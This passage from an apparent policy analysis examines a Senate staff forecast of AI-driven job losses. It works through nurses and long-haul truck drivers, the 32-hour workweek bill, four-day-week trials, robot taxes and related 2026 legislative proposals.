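The projection can also show how much time AI would have to save before nursing jobs began to disappear. Suppose patients in 2035 need as much care as 3,660,100 nurses could give without AI. If AI saves a share *s* of every shift and employers use all of it to cut staff, then:

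*Nursing jobs in 2035* = 3,660,100 × (1 − *s*)

| Share of each shift saved | Time in a 12-hour shift | Nursing jobs in 2035 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 3,660,000 | +195,000 |
| 5.3% | 38 minutes | 3,465,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 hour 12 minutes | 3,294,000 | −171,000 |
| 20% | 2 hours 24 minutes | 2,928,000 | −537,000 |
| 40% | 4 hours 48 minutes | 2,196,000 | −1,269,000 |

Saving 38 minutes would cancel all the projected growth, and good documentation software might achieve that. The table therefore gives some support to people who worry about nursing jobs, even if they think 40% is far too high.

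However, the assumption that employers use all the saved time to cut staff is probably wrong. Many wards could use the time for patients who now wait for pain relief or help getting to the bathroom. If hospitals kept half of a 20% saving for better care, the loss would be 171,000 jobs instead of 537,000. The table also counts some savings twice, because BLS already allows for technology improving at its usual pace.

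For employment of registered nurses to fall by the staff's figure, AI would have to save nearly five hours of every 12-hour shift, and employers would have to turn all of that time into job cuts. Even if nurses spent a third of their time on documentation and AI did all of it without anyone checking, that would save only four hours. The rest would have to come from physical care or from conversations with patients and doctors.

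Forecasters on *Registered Nurses*, a page on the prediction site Metaculus, give similar reasons for expecting the occupation to hold up. One thinks AI will handle routine administrative work well and slightly reduce the need for nurses, but that the aging population will increase it much more. Another doubts that AI will materially harm nursing roles even over a decade. These are informed opinions, not measurements, but unlike GPT-4.1 in the staff's exercise, the forecasters considered demand for care as well as nurses' tasks.

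If hospitals did need far fewer nurses, they could make most of the cuts without layoffs. WageDex gives 180,800 openings a year, about 89% of them to replace nurses who retire or change occupation. That comes to 1.6 million replacements in ten years. Employers could eliminate 1.31 million jobs by leaving about 81% of those positions empty, which would mostly hurt new graduates.

### Why highway driving comes first

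Long highway routes suit self-driving trucks better than city streets do because traffic moves in one direction, there are few pedestrians, and a company can map and test the same road thousands of times. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the work as mostly driving down a highway along a known route, which makes it look straightforward to automate. Paxton adds that the industry seemed close to taking off for years but didn't, and that many of its startups had failed by the early 2020s.

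Long routes also offer the largest savings, because human drivers have to rest. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, federal rules allow up to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working period, followed by at least 10 hours off duty. At 55 miles an hour, a 1,000-mile trip takes about 18 hours of driving, so a person driving alone has to stop for 10 hours and arrives after about 28. A driverless truck could make the trip in about 18 hours, plus any stops for fuel. A 200-mile trip doesn't require the 10-hour break, so a driverless truck would save no time by skipping it.

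For urgent shipments, companies sometimes send two drivers so that one can sleep while the other drives. A driverless truck would be just as fast without needing either driver, so these trips may be among the first to be automated.

Drivers also do much besides driving. They secure cargo, inspect the trailer before and after each trip, report mechanical problems, keep a log and sometimes load or unload. A company can give most of this work to people at a terminal, but somebody still has to go to the truck if a strap comes loose or a tire bursts 200 miles from the nearest depot.

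For this reason, driverless trucks mostly run between terminals near highways, while local drivers handle the streets at either end. If a load takes one person 11 hours on the highway and three hours at the two ends, including inspections and coupling the trailer, a driverless truck removes 11 of those 14 hours, or 79% of the human work. The staff's formula gives 12% for the driving tasks, which is far too low for long-haul drivers.

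Those drivers are only part of the occupation. Others bring concrete to building sites, collect milk from farms or make several deliveries a day in one city. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation*, trucking companies employed 900,880 heavy truck drivers in 2025, and some of those worked locally. Most of the other 1.3 million or so worked for wholesalers, manufacturers, builders and other businesses, or for themselves.

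The Senate staff's estimate of 1.03 million lost jobs exceeds the number of drivers employed by trucking companies. Adding self-employed drivers, who hold about 7% of the jobs in the occupation, raises that number to roughly 1.06 million. Reaching the staff's figure would therefore require automating much local and specialized driving as well as long highway routes.

### How many driverless trucks there are

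Aurora Innovation, which makes self-driving systems for trucks, began driverless commercial trips between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. Paxton reports that its trucks had driven 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026. A long-haul driver covers about 100,000 miles a year, so that total equals a year's work for four or five people.

Some of those trips had a person in the cab, because a few weeks after the launch Aurora put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks. The observer didn't drive, but Aurora was still paying someone to be in the truck.

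Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks in service by the end of 2026, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on its second-quarter results. It expects its freight service to earn about $80 million a year at that size. Since it aims to charge more than $2 a mile, that would mean up to 40 million miles a year, or 200,000 per truck. This is more than one person could legally drive, since 60 hours every week at 55 miles an hour comes to about 172,000 miles a year.

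According to the same report, Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. Even at $4 a mile, twice Aurora's target price, that revenue would represent 500,000 miles in three months, more than all its driverless miles up to then, so much of its paid freight probably still traveled with a person at the wheel.

Production is about to grow. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Aurora introduced its second generation of trucks in July 2026, with cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles. According to CFi.CN, hardware costs fell by more than half. Roush, which will install the equipment, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

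Hirschbach Motor Lines, a freight carrier, plans to add 500 of Aurora's trucks in 2027 and 2028. The two companies have signed a memorandum of understanding, which usually doesn't commit the buyer.

Other companies have started with different kinds of work. Kodiak's first driverless trucks hauled sand on private roads with little traffic in the West Texas oilfields. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Kodiak's founder now talks about giving priority to highways, and that Volvo and its partners have launched a service in Texas. Gatik runs shorter, repeated routes between warehouses and stores. If Gatik's approach spreads, local drivers would have less protection from automation than under the highway model.

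### What the companies tell investors

The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff quote these companies as evidence that the industry wants to spend less on workers. Kodiak told investors that it would address "high labor costs", and Gatik promises lower transportation costs on its website. In a July 2025 presentation, Aurora claimed that it could cut customers' driver costs by about 24 to 40%, and listed "no workers compensation" and "no ongoing driver training" among the advantages.

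The staff are right about the motive, but the 24 to 40% figure measures the saving in money, not the share of drivers who would lose their jobs. On a driverless route, the customer pays Aurora instead of a driver, so all the driving jobs on that route could disappear even if the customer saved very little.

Starting in 2027, Aurora plans to move customers to a subscription in which they own the trucks and pay Aurora more than 85 cents a mile for the driving. If 85 cents is 24 to 40% less than the cost of a human driver, a human driver costs roughly $1.12 to $1.42 a mile.

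That seems high compared with wages alone. Heavy truck drivers at trucking companies earned a median of $29 an hour in 2025, or about 53 cents a mile at 55 miles an hour. This is well below Aurora's price, so the claimed saving must depend on other costs, such as benefits, recruitment, insurance and time spent waiting at warehouses, or on driving each truck more miles. A company that already keeps its drivers for years and its trucks busy would save less than claimed in the presentation, and perhaps nothing.

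Replacing the driver would lower the cost of freight by between 12 and 22%, if everything else costs $1.15 a mile, the gap between Aurora's two prices. Businesses would then ship more, which would create work for local drivers at both ends of the highway routes but wouldn't bring back jobs on the highway itself.

### Safety and the law

The 440,000 miles say almost nothing about whether driverless trucks kill fewer people. Large trucks in the United States are involved in somewhere between one and two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, then:

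*Chance of no fatal crash* = *e*^(−*rate* × *miles*)

At 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a human-driven truck would have a 99.3% chance of covering 440,000 miles without one. Doing the same with a driverless truck would show only that it isn't extraordinarily dangerous. To be 95% confident that its trucks' fatal crash rate is no higher than 1.5, a company would need about 200 million miles without a fatal crash. That would take five years with 200 trucks each driving 200,000 miles a year, or one year with 1,000 trucks. Less serious crashes are more common and can provide evidence sooner, as long as companies all report them in the same way.

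There is a strong case for trying to automate trucking. Truck drivers have one of the highest rates of fatal injury of any occupation, and 578 people working in truck transportation died on the job in 2024. Automation would remove the risk of a truck driver falling asleep or driving drunk. But software can make errors that a person wouldn't, and because every truck runs the same software, one fault could affect the whole fleet at once.

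Federal trucking rules are written for human drivers. For example, a driver has to be able to hear a forced whisper from five feet away, which makes no sense as a requirement for software. Another rule requires the driver of a stopped truck to put warning triangles on the road. Aurora asked regulators to let it use flashing lights on the cab instead, because nobody would be on board to set out the triangles.

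State law matters as much. Texas allows driverless trucks, which is one reason so many companies operate there. California's legislature passed Teamsters-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person on board heavy autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

A law of that kind would remove most of the reason to buy the system. The customer would pay a person's wages on top of Aurora's 85 cents a mile, and would gain little speed if that person still had to stop and rest. If Congress or enough large states required a person on board, job losses among drivers could not reach the staff's figure, whatever the technology could do. On routes that cross several states, one state's law could stop a service.

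### What 47% of drivers would require

Truck drivers' jobs haven't begun to disappear. Trucking companies had 1,471,300 employees of all kinds in October 2026, about 5,000 more than in July, and their prices rose by 10% over the same period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that heavy truck driving jobs would grow by 4%, or 89,300, between 2024 and 2034. It expects transportation and warehousing as a whole to grow by 3.1% through 2035, partly because of online shopping.

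None of this is strong evidence about driverless trucks, because there are so few of them. If each does the work of two drivers, Aurora's planned 200 trucks would replace 400 people, or about 0.02% of the occupation, which is too small a change for any employment survey to detect.

On the same assumption, replacing 1.03 million drivers would take about 516,000 trucks. The table below starts with 1,000 trucks built in 2027 and shows how fast production would have to grow.

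| Growth in production | Trucks built in 2035 | All trucks built, 2027–2035 | Drivers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| 50% a year | 25,600 | 74,900 | 150,000 |
| Doubles every year | 256,000 | 511,000 | 1,022,000 |

Doubling every year would bring the total almost exactly to the staff's figure by the end of 2035. In that last year, manufacturers would have to build 256,000 driverless trucks, about as many as the heavy trucks of all kinds that American companies buy in a typical year. At 200,000 miles a year, hardware that lasts a million miles would wear out after five years, but this hardly changes the last row because most of the trucks in it are new.

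The table starts with only one company's planned production, and rivals will add to that. Growth could also be very fast for a few years. FleetOwner reports that Aurora expects its 2027 revenue to be 150% above its late-2026 level. But in the second half of the doubling path, customers would have to replace trucks long before they wear out, and there may not be enough long highway routes for half a million trucks. A loss of 150,000 driving jobs by 2035 seems much more plausible than a loss of a million, though it would still be severe for long-haul drivers.

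### Why similar percentages mean different things

AI that helps nurses is mostly software, so a hospital system can give it to thousands of them within months. Each nurse then saves part of a shift, and managers have to decide how to use that time, so AI could affect almost every nurse while eliminating few nursing jobs. Driverless trucks take longer to introduce because a company has to build them, prove them safe and get permission for each route. Once they run without drivers, however, nobody is needed for the highway driving on that route, so they could eliminate most jobs on certain routes without affecting other drivers.

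The next table compares what employers would need to do to reach the staff's figures. The growth in output per worker is what they would need if the amount of care and freight stayed the same, and they would need more if demand grew. The replacement figures are calculated from BLS projections for 2025 to 2035 in nursing and 2024 to 2034 in trucking.

| | Registered nurses | Heavy truck drivers |
|---|---|---|
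| Jobs lost in the staff's prediction | 1,309,563 | 1,031,940 |
| Growth in output per worker needed | 5.2% a year | 6.5% a year |
| Workers to replace over ten years | 1.6 million | 2.3 million |
| Share of those positions to leave empty | 81% | 45% |

Trucking companies are a long way from that kind of productivity growth. Their output per hour of work fell in 2021, 2022 and 2023, then rose by 3.9% in 2024, which left it slightly lower than in 2020.

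Trucking companies could shrink without layoffs much more easily than hospitals could. So many people leave truck driving that employers need to replace more than the entire workforce in a decade. Employers could cut as many jobs as the Senate staff report predicts by leaving fewer than half of those openings unfilled, and many current drivers would never lose a job to automation.

Nurses also train for longer than truck drivers, so a wrong prediction would do more damage in nursing. A truck-driving course takes three to six months, and someone who takes one in 2026 can soon find out whether companies are still hiring. A bachelor's degree in nursing takes about four years. If students avoided it because they had read that AI would take 40% of the jobs, and the jobs were still there in 2030, hospitals would be short of nurses just as more old people needed them. Training more would take years.

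## The four-day week and the report's other remedies

The first remedy on the Senate staff's list is a 32-hour workweek with no loss in pay, an idea that predates their estimate of 97 million lost jobs. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill for it in 2021. Sanders introduced a Senate version in 2024, a year before his staff used GPT-4.1 for the estimate. ITIF complains that the estimate only serves to justify policies Sanders already wanted. The dates support that complaint, but they also mean that the case for a shorter week doesn't depend on the estimate.

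The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff argue for a shorter week to give people more free time as machines make them more productive. They write about leisure, family, education and stress, and never claim that shorter hours would save jobs by spreading a shrinking amount of work over more people.

### How the bill would shorten the week

The 2024 text of the U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act* would still let people work 40 hours a week, but employers would owe overtime sooner. Under current federal law, employers owe most hourly workers one and a half times their regular pay after 40 hours in a week. The bill would lower that threshold to 38 hours, starting at least 180 days after it became law, and then by two hours each year until it reached 32. Employers would also owe overtime after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12. They could not cut a covered employee's weekly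 pay or benefits because of the change.

The table shows what this would mean for someone who now earns $800 for 40 hours, assuming the regular hourly rate is the protected weekly pay divided by the new standard hours.

| Standard week | Hourly rate | Cost of keeping this employee on 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $20.00 | $800 |
| 38 hours | $21.05 | $863 |
| 36 hours | $22.22 | $933 |
| 34 hours | $23.53 | $1,012 |
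| 32 hours | $25.00 | $1,100 |

At the end of the phase-in, an employer that had paid a worker $800 for 40 hours could pay 37.5% more for the same hours, or pay $800 for 32 hours, which is 25% more per hour. The bill's sponsors hope most employers would shorten the week.

The pay protection seems to cover only workers already employed when the threshold drops. New hires have no earlier pay for the employer to reduce, so a company with high turnover could gradually bring hourly pay back down, as far as the minimum wage and competition for workers allowed.

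The bill also leaves out everyone legally exempt from overtime, including many salaried managers and professionals. The staff name teachers and truckers among the excluded groups and propose ending all such exclusions, but that would require another change in the law. Without that change, most long-haul truck drivers, whose occupation the report features prominently, would not get a 32-hour week.

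Many hospital nurses already work three 12-hour shifts a week, or 36 hours. Under the daily rule, a hospital would owe overtime for the last four hours of each shift, so the same schedule would cost a sixth more, the equivalent of 42 hours' pay. The hospital could avoid the overtime by switching to eight-hour shifts, but nurses would then work more days.

Takano and Sanders reintroduced the bill on September 8, 2026, with support from the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and National Nurses United, according to Representative Takano's *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026). The Fortune article *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring* (Sataua, 2026) describes the same gradual phase-in.

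### Whether pay has fallen behind productivity

The staff justify the shorter week mainly with a chart showing that since 1973, productivity has risen 150% and corporate profits more than 370%, while the average worker's real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. By this reasoning, employers owe workers a share of decades of gains and could provide part of it as shorter hours.

ITIF correctly objects that the chart compares total profits with average wages. Total profits grow whenever the economy adds companies and workers, even if each worker and each dollar of capital earns the same as before. But ITIF's replacement, a 649% rise in total wages from 1982 to 2025, has a similar flaw. It appears not to be adjusted for inflation, whereas the staff's profit figure must have been adjusted, because unadjusted profits have grown roughly thirtyfold since 1973.

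Consumer prices more than tripled between 1982 and 2025, and the number of jobs grew by almost 80%. After adjusting for both, ITIF's 649% increase becomes a rise of roughly a quarter in real pay per job over 43 years, which hardly rebuts the complaint that pay has grown slowly.

The staff's wage figure also makes pay look worse than it is because it ignores the fall in working hours. It measures weekly pay for workers below management level, whose average week shrank from about 37 hours in 1973 to about 34 in 2025. They earn around 3% less a week for about 9% fewer hours, so their real hourly pay has risen by several percent. Part of the drop in hours comes from the spread of part-time jobs, which many people take because they can't find full-time work. Still, it is odd that a chart used to support a bill about working time doesn't account for hours.

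Takano's comparison is fairer because it uses pay per hour. He says productivity has risen 93.2% since 1979 and wages 33.7%. Sataua traces nearly identical numbers to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, whose pay figure is for typical workers. ITIF answers that the gap disappears once economists measure productivity and pay properly.

Much of this disagreement is about whose pay to count. Suppose five workers earn $40,000 each, and output per worker doubles. Four of them now earn $52,000, and the fifth, now an executive, earns $192,000. Average pay has doubled along with productivity, but typical pay has risen only 30%. Economists who find no gap generally use average compensation, including benefits and the pay of top earners, and adjust it for inflation using the prices of what companies produce instead of what households buy. This is a good way to find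 out whether labor as a whole has kept its share, but not whether the gains reached a typical cashier.

Sanders said in September 2026 that nearly $80 trillion in wealth had been redistributed from the bottom 90% to the top 1%. This misdescribes the underlying estimate, which measures rising income inequality rather than a transfer of existing wealth. The research organization RAND estimated that the bottom 90% would have earned $79 trillion more since 1975 if incomes had stayed as evenly distributed as they were then.

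If Takano's figures are right, hourly wages would be about 45% higher had they kept pace with productivity. A 32-hour week at the same pay would raise them by 25%, a little over half of that. Even if that raise is fair, someone would still have to pay for it. If a company spends 60% of its income on wages and its output falls by a fifth, wages would take up 75% of its remaining income. Few companies could cover that out of profits, so the shorter week depends heavily on workers getting more done per hour. The bill allows about three and a half years for the change, but at the average growth rate since 1973, about 1.8% a year, productivity would take almost 13 years to rise by 25%, and workers would get no raises in the meantime.

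### Doing the same work in four days

Organizers of four-day-week trials usually ask companies to keep pay at 100%, cut hours to 80% and aim for 100% of the previous output. Three sets of trials provide most of the evidence.

| | Iceland, 2015–2019 | United Kingdom, 2022 | Six countries, published 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | More than 2,500 | About 2,900 | 2,896 |
| Employers | City and national government workplaces | 61 organizations | 141 organizations |
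| Comparison group | At a few workplaces | None | 285 workers at 12 companies |
| Change in hours | From 40 to 35 or 36 | From 38 to 34 on average | About 5 fewer on average |

The research groups Autonomy and Alda reported that during Iceland's trials of a shorter week, services and productivity stayed the same or improved at most workplaces, and staff felt less stressed. Unions later negotiated shorter hours, or the right to ask for them, for about 86% of the workforce, but in much of the private sector the week shrank by only 35 minutes. The trials are good evidence for a 36-hour week in public offices but only weak evidence for a 32-hour week elsewhere.

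Fifty-six of the 61 British organizations chose to continue the four-day week after six months. About 71% of employees reported less burnout, and revenue rose by an average of 1.4% over the trial at the 23 organizations that supplied revenue data. The trial had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of this would have happened anyway in the second half of 2022, when British companies were still recovering from the pandemic and prices were rising by around 10% a year.

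The largest study, published by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues in Nature Human Behaviour in July 2025, followed workers in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand for six months. Burnout fell and job satisfaction, mental health and physical health improved among workers at companies that shortened the week, relative to workers at companies that did not. Those whose hours fell by eight or more a week improved most, which makes it more likely that the shorter week was the cause. Better sleep, less fatigue and a stronger sense of being able to do the job well accounted for much of the benefit.

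These improvements are probably real, even though workers who like a three-day weekend have a reason to rate the trial highly. The results for companies are much less certain, because every company had volunteered. Suppose 1,000 employers consider a four-day week and only the 60 most confident of success sign up. If 55 of them succeed, the success rate among volunteers is 92%, but a law would also apply to the 940 more reluctant employers. Adding a comparison group doesn't show how those employers would fare, because it only shows how the volunteers would have fared without the change.

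The volunteers also had work that was easy to compress. Two thirds of the British organizations had 25 employees or fewer, and many were in marketing, professional services or charities. An office can save time by canceling meetings, but a shop needs cashiers whenever it is open, and a nursing home needs staff around the clock. When the Svartedalen care home in Gothenburg, Sweden, cut its assistant nurses' days from eight hours to six without cutting their pay, the city had to hire about 17 more people to cover the shifts of fewer than 70 nurses. The staff were healthier and the residents got more attention, but the city's costs rose.

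AI could help shorten the week in jobs that can't save time by dropping meetings. According to Sataua, Schor estimated in 2026 that productivity gains from AI could let 35 million US workers, 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade. Schor is one of the best-known advocates of the four-day week, and even this estimate leaves out most workers.

### Spreading the work over more people

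If a trial succeeds and employees finish in 32 hours what used to take 40, the employer has no reason to hire more people. A shorter week spreads work over more people only when output per hour rises too little to make up for the lost hours, as at Svartedalen, and then someone has to pay the additional workers.

The most that job sharing could achieve can be calculated by assuming that everyone works 40 hours a week, that the amount of work left after automation is fixed, and that any worker can do any of it. These assumptions amount to the lump-of-labor view that ITIF criticizes, but because they favor job sharing, they give an upper limit on its effect.

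| Share of work hours that machines take | Employed at 40 hours | Employed at 32 hours | Week needed to employ everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 100% | 32 hours |
| 30% | 70% | 87.5% | 28 hours |
| 40% | 60% | 75% | 24 hours |
| 58% | 42% | 52.5% | 16.8 hours |

The staff's figure of 97 million is about 58% of US jobs. If that many were lost, a 32-hour week would raise employment from 42% of workers to 52.5%. That would restore about 18 million jobs but leave almost 80 million people out of work. The shorter week could fully offset the losses only if the total hours of work needed fell by 20% or less. The real effect would be smaller, since many Americans already work fewer than 32 hours.

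The same scenario makes the shorter week easy to afford. If the economy produced as much as before with 42% of the hours, output per hour would grow by about 9% a year for ten years, enough to pay for a 32-hour week in under three years. However, this is also the scenario in which a 32-hour week does least to solve unemployment. If AI progress is slow, a 32-hour week could offset most of the job losses, but companies would struggle to pay for it.

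The effect on employment also depends on how employers respond to the higher hourly cost of labor. If they kept total hours the same after a 25% rise, they would need 25% more workers. If they cut total hours by 20%, employment would stay the same, and if they cut more than that, it would fall. AI makes a fall more likely than in the past, because employers who find workers too expensive have more machines they could use instead.

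France tried a smaller cut in 1982, when it lowered its standard week from 40 hours to 39 and kept most workers' pay the same. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz compared people who had been working 40 hours with similar people who already worked less, and estimated that the change eliminated 2 to 4% of the affected jobs. Job losses were heaviest among minimum-wage workers, because their employers could not offset the higher hourly pay by holding back later raises.

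France cut the week again, to 35 hours, with laws passed in 1998 and 2000. The labor ministry's researchers credited the policy with about 350,000 jobs. But the government had also cut employers' payroll taxes and given them more freedom over schedules, and either could have created jobs without shorter hours. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá compared large firms, which had to switch first, with small ones, and found more turnover but no gain in total employment. Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer studied Alsace-Moselle, where employers could count two extra local holidays toward the reduction and so cut hours by less. They found that employment there did no worse than in the rest of France.

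In West Germany, unions negotiated shorter weeks industry by industry from 1985, partly to reduce unemployment. Jennifer Hunt found that hourly wages rose roughly enough to protect workers' pay, so people who kept their jobs gained, but that the policy probably lowered employment overall.

Portugal's experience was better. A 1996 law cut the maximum standard week from 44 hours to 40 and made schedules more flexible. Pedro Raposo and Jan van Ours found that monthly pay stayed about the same and that fewer jobs disappeared at the affected firms. Cyprien Batut, Andrea Garnero and Alessandro Tondini later examined reforms in five European countries together, including France and Portugal, and found no significant effect on employment.

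These studies give little reason to expect a shorter week to create many jobs. They also don't support predictions of disaster, except perhaps for the lowest-paid workers. The largest cut in hours they studied was about 10%, half of what the Sanders bill would require, and in France taxpayers covered part of the cost.

### Whether the tax code favors machines

If a shorter week makes each hour of human work 25% more expensive, a tax on machines could offset the added incentive to automate. The staff propose to stop companies from writing off the cost of equipment immediately or much faster than it wears out, which they estimate would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. Divided among 97 million displaced workers, that would be a one-time payment of about $15,500 each. The staff also propose a direct excise tax on AI and automation, but they don't specify the rate or what the tax would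 cover.

The staff rely on *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a 2020 study for the Brookings Institution by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. The three economists estimated that taxes took 25 to 33% of income from labor, but only about 10% of the return on equipment and software in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. An employer could therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that was no more productive.

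ITIF denies the bias, arguing that companies can deduct wages in the first year but generally could not do the same for equipment before the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, makes the same argument in a reply to the Sanders report. Both are right that a delayed deduction is worth less, but the 2017 law had already let companies write off most equipment immediately until the end of 2022.

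The delay also matters less than they imply. If a company spends $100,000 on a machine and deducts it in five equal yearly amounts, starting at once, the deductions are worth about $19,100 today, assuming a 21% tax rate and 5% interest. An immediate deduction would be worth $21,000, so the delay costs about $1,900. If the company spends the $100,000 on wages instead, it owes another $7,650 in payroll taxes, or about $6,000 after deducting them. The company owes no payroll tax on a machine, although the machine's price includes the payroll taxes of the people who built it, and some states tax equipment as property. Economists generally think workers bear much of the payroll tax through lower wages, but the tax still leaves a gap between what the employer pays and what the worker receives. The staff's argument is stronger, especially now that companies can again write off equipment immediately.

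A bias in the tax code doesn't by itself justify a robot tax. Acemoglu and colleagues, whose study underlies the staff's tax proposals, concluded that the best system would tax capital at about 27% and labor at about 18%, with no special tax on automation. They estimated that this would raise employment by about 4%. At 2023 employment levels, that is 6.7 million jobs, only about 7% of the number the staff expect to be lost to automation. If Congress could not change those rates, an automation tax of around 10% would raise employment by a little over 1%.

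Other economists have used different methods and also arrived at low rates. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated how much a government should tax robots to help the workers whom robots hurt, and arrived at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that the best tax starts at around 5% and falls to zero over a few decades, as the workers who can't retrain retire. Both studies drew on data about earlier machines. A technology that kept displacing new groups of workers could justify a tax for longer.

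Rates this low would change few decisions to automate. Suppose a clerk costs $20 an hour and a machine can do the same work for $19. A 3.7% tax would raise the machine's cost to $19.70, which is still cheaper than the clerk. A 10% tax would raise it to $20.90 and save the clerk's job. A machine that costs $2 an hour would remain cheaper at any tax rate anyone has suggested. A modest robot tax would mostly discourage what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so technologies, which society can easily do without.

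### Deciding what counts as a robot

Rinehart thinks advocates avoid writing a bill because they can't define a robot. His example is the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs machinery. Low-skilled workers often operate controller-run machines and check the products between steps, so a tax on the controllers could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the center-right American Action Forum, asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

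Rinehart also considers the tax redundant, because corporate, capital gains and property taxes already apply to automation. This argument is less convincing, since the dispute is over whether those taxes are too low compared with the taxes on work.

The effect on investment is a more serious worry. ITIF warns that a robot tax would slow wage growth and could shift much of American manufacturing to China. A factory owner can avoid a US tax on robots by making the goods abroad, where the robots cost less, which moves both the robots and the remaining jobs out of the United States. In a January 2026 paper for Brookings, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood compare taxing AI's computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. But the Tax Foundation lists them among the advocates of taxes on robot services and on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The two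 positions are compatible if the tax falls on what consumers buy rather than on companies' equipment.

The argument for a new source of revenue is stronger than the argument for a robot tax. About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). If AI moved a large part of national income from wages to profits, the government would collect less just as more people needed help.

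### Shares, board seats and unemployment insurance

The staff would also require large companies to hand at least 20% of their stock to workers over ten years, through funds the workers control. People laid off because of AI would get part of their severance in shares. A worker's gain would depend mostly on the employer. Walmart made a profit of $19.4 billion in 2024, and a fifth of that comes to about $1,850 for each of its 2.1 million employees. JPMorgan Chase made $58.5 billion with about 317,000 employees, so a fifth of its profit comes to about $37,000 each. Nurses at nonprofit hospitals and cashiers in small shops would get nothing.

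Workers would elect at least 45% of the directors at large companies, an idea the staff borrow from Germany. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested a weaker version of the German system, in which workers hold a third of the seats. They compared companies founded just before and just after a 1994 change that exempted new companies from the rule. Worker directors had little or no effect on wages, and companies that had them invested more in equipment. That should reassure investors, but it is less encouraging for workers who hope for a veto over automation.

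Better unemployment insurance is the least disputed remedy. ITIF supports improving it, and Rinehart says that even if AI turns out to be different from earlier technology, that would be an argument for better help in changing jobs. The staff want to expand and modernize the system but don't specify a benefit level or duration. Most states now pay for up to 26 weeks, which would cover a six-month job search but not a two-year one. Many new graduates don't qualify, although the employment data suggest that AI may be affecting them first.

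### What had become of these ideas by late 2026

Members of Congress introduced versions of most of the staff's proposals in 2026. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes many of them. Leddy, of Thomson Reuters, covers the proposals on data centers, and *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026) covers the plan for unemployment benefits.

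| Senate staff's proposal | Closest proposal in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 32-hour week | Sanders and Takano's bill, reintroduced in September |
| End fast write-offs for equipment | A draft by Senator Wyden and a bill from Senator Warner, for data centers only |
| Robot tax | Tax on large AI companies, from Representatives Casar, Foushee and Jacobs |
| 20% of stock for workers | Sanders's one-time 50% levy on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI |
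| Better unemployment insurance | Senator Kelly's fund, paid for by taxes on AI and digital advertising |
| Reporting of layoffs due to automation | Several bills, at least one of them bipartisan |

All of these are bills or drafts, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will expire. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that Democrats were still trying to define a clear position on AI and work.

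The tax proposed by Casar and colleagues goes furthest toward solving the problem of definition. Companies would owe the greater of 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their revenue from AI services, so nobody would have to count robots. The money would pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care. But according to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that runs a freely available model itself would owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would have to decide why a company had adopted AI, which is hard to prove.

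Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise if it goes higher. With unemployment at 4% in November 2026, companies would pay the minimum. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) extends a leading economic model of automation and concludes that any fixed tax policy is too fragile, because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly help them. Tying the tax to unemployment partly addresses this problem because the rates adjust to what happens, though they could also rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

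Sanders now proposes giving the whole public shares in AI companies, rather than giving workers shares in their own employers. That would include the nurses and cashiers whom the 20% plan leaves out. The idea has found support outside his party. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders to discuss a public stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes President Trump as saying that a partnership between the public and the companies "would be a beautiful thing."

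ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, has a model bill called *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* that would ban special taxes on computing power and AI subscriptions. State bills for a shorter work week have also fared poorly. A California proposal for a 32-hour week at large companies stalled in 2022, and the sponsor of a Maryland bill for a pilot program withdrew it in 2023.

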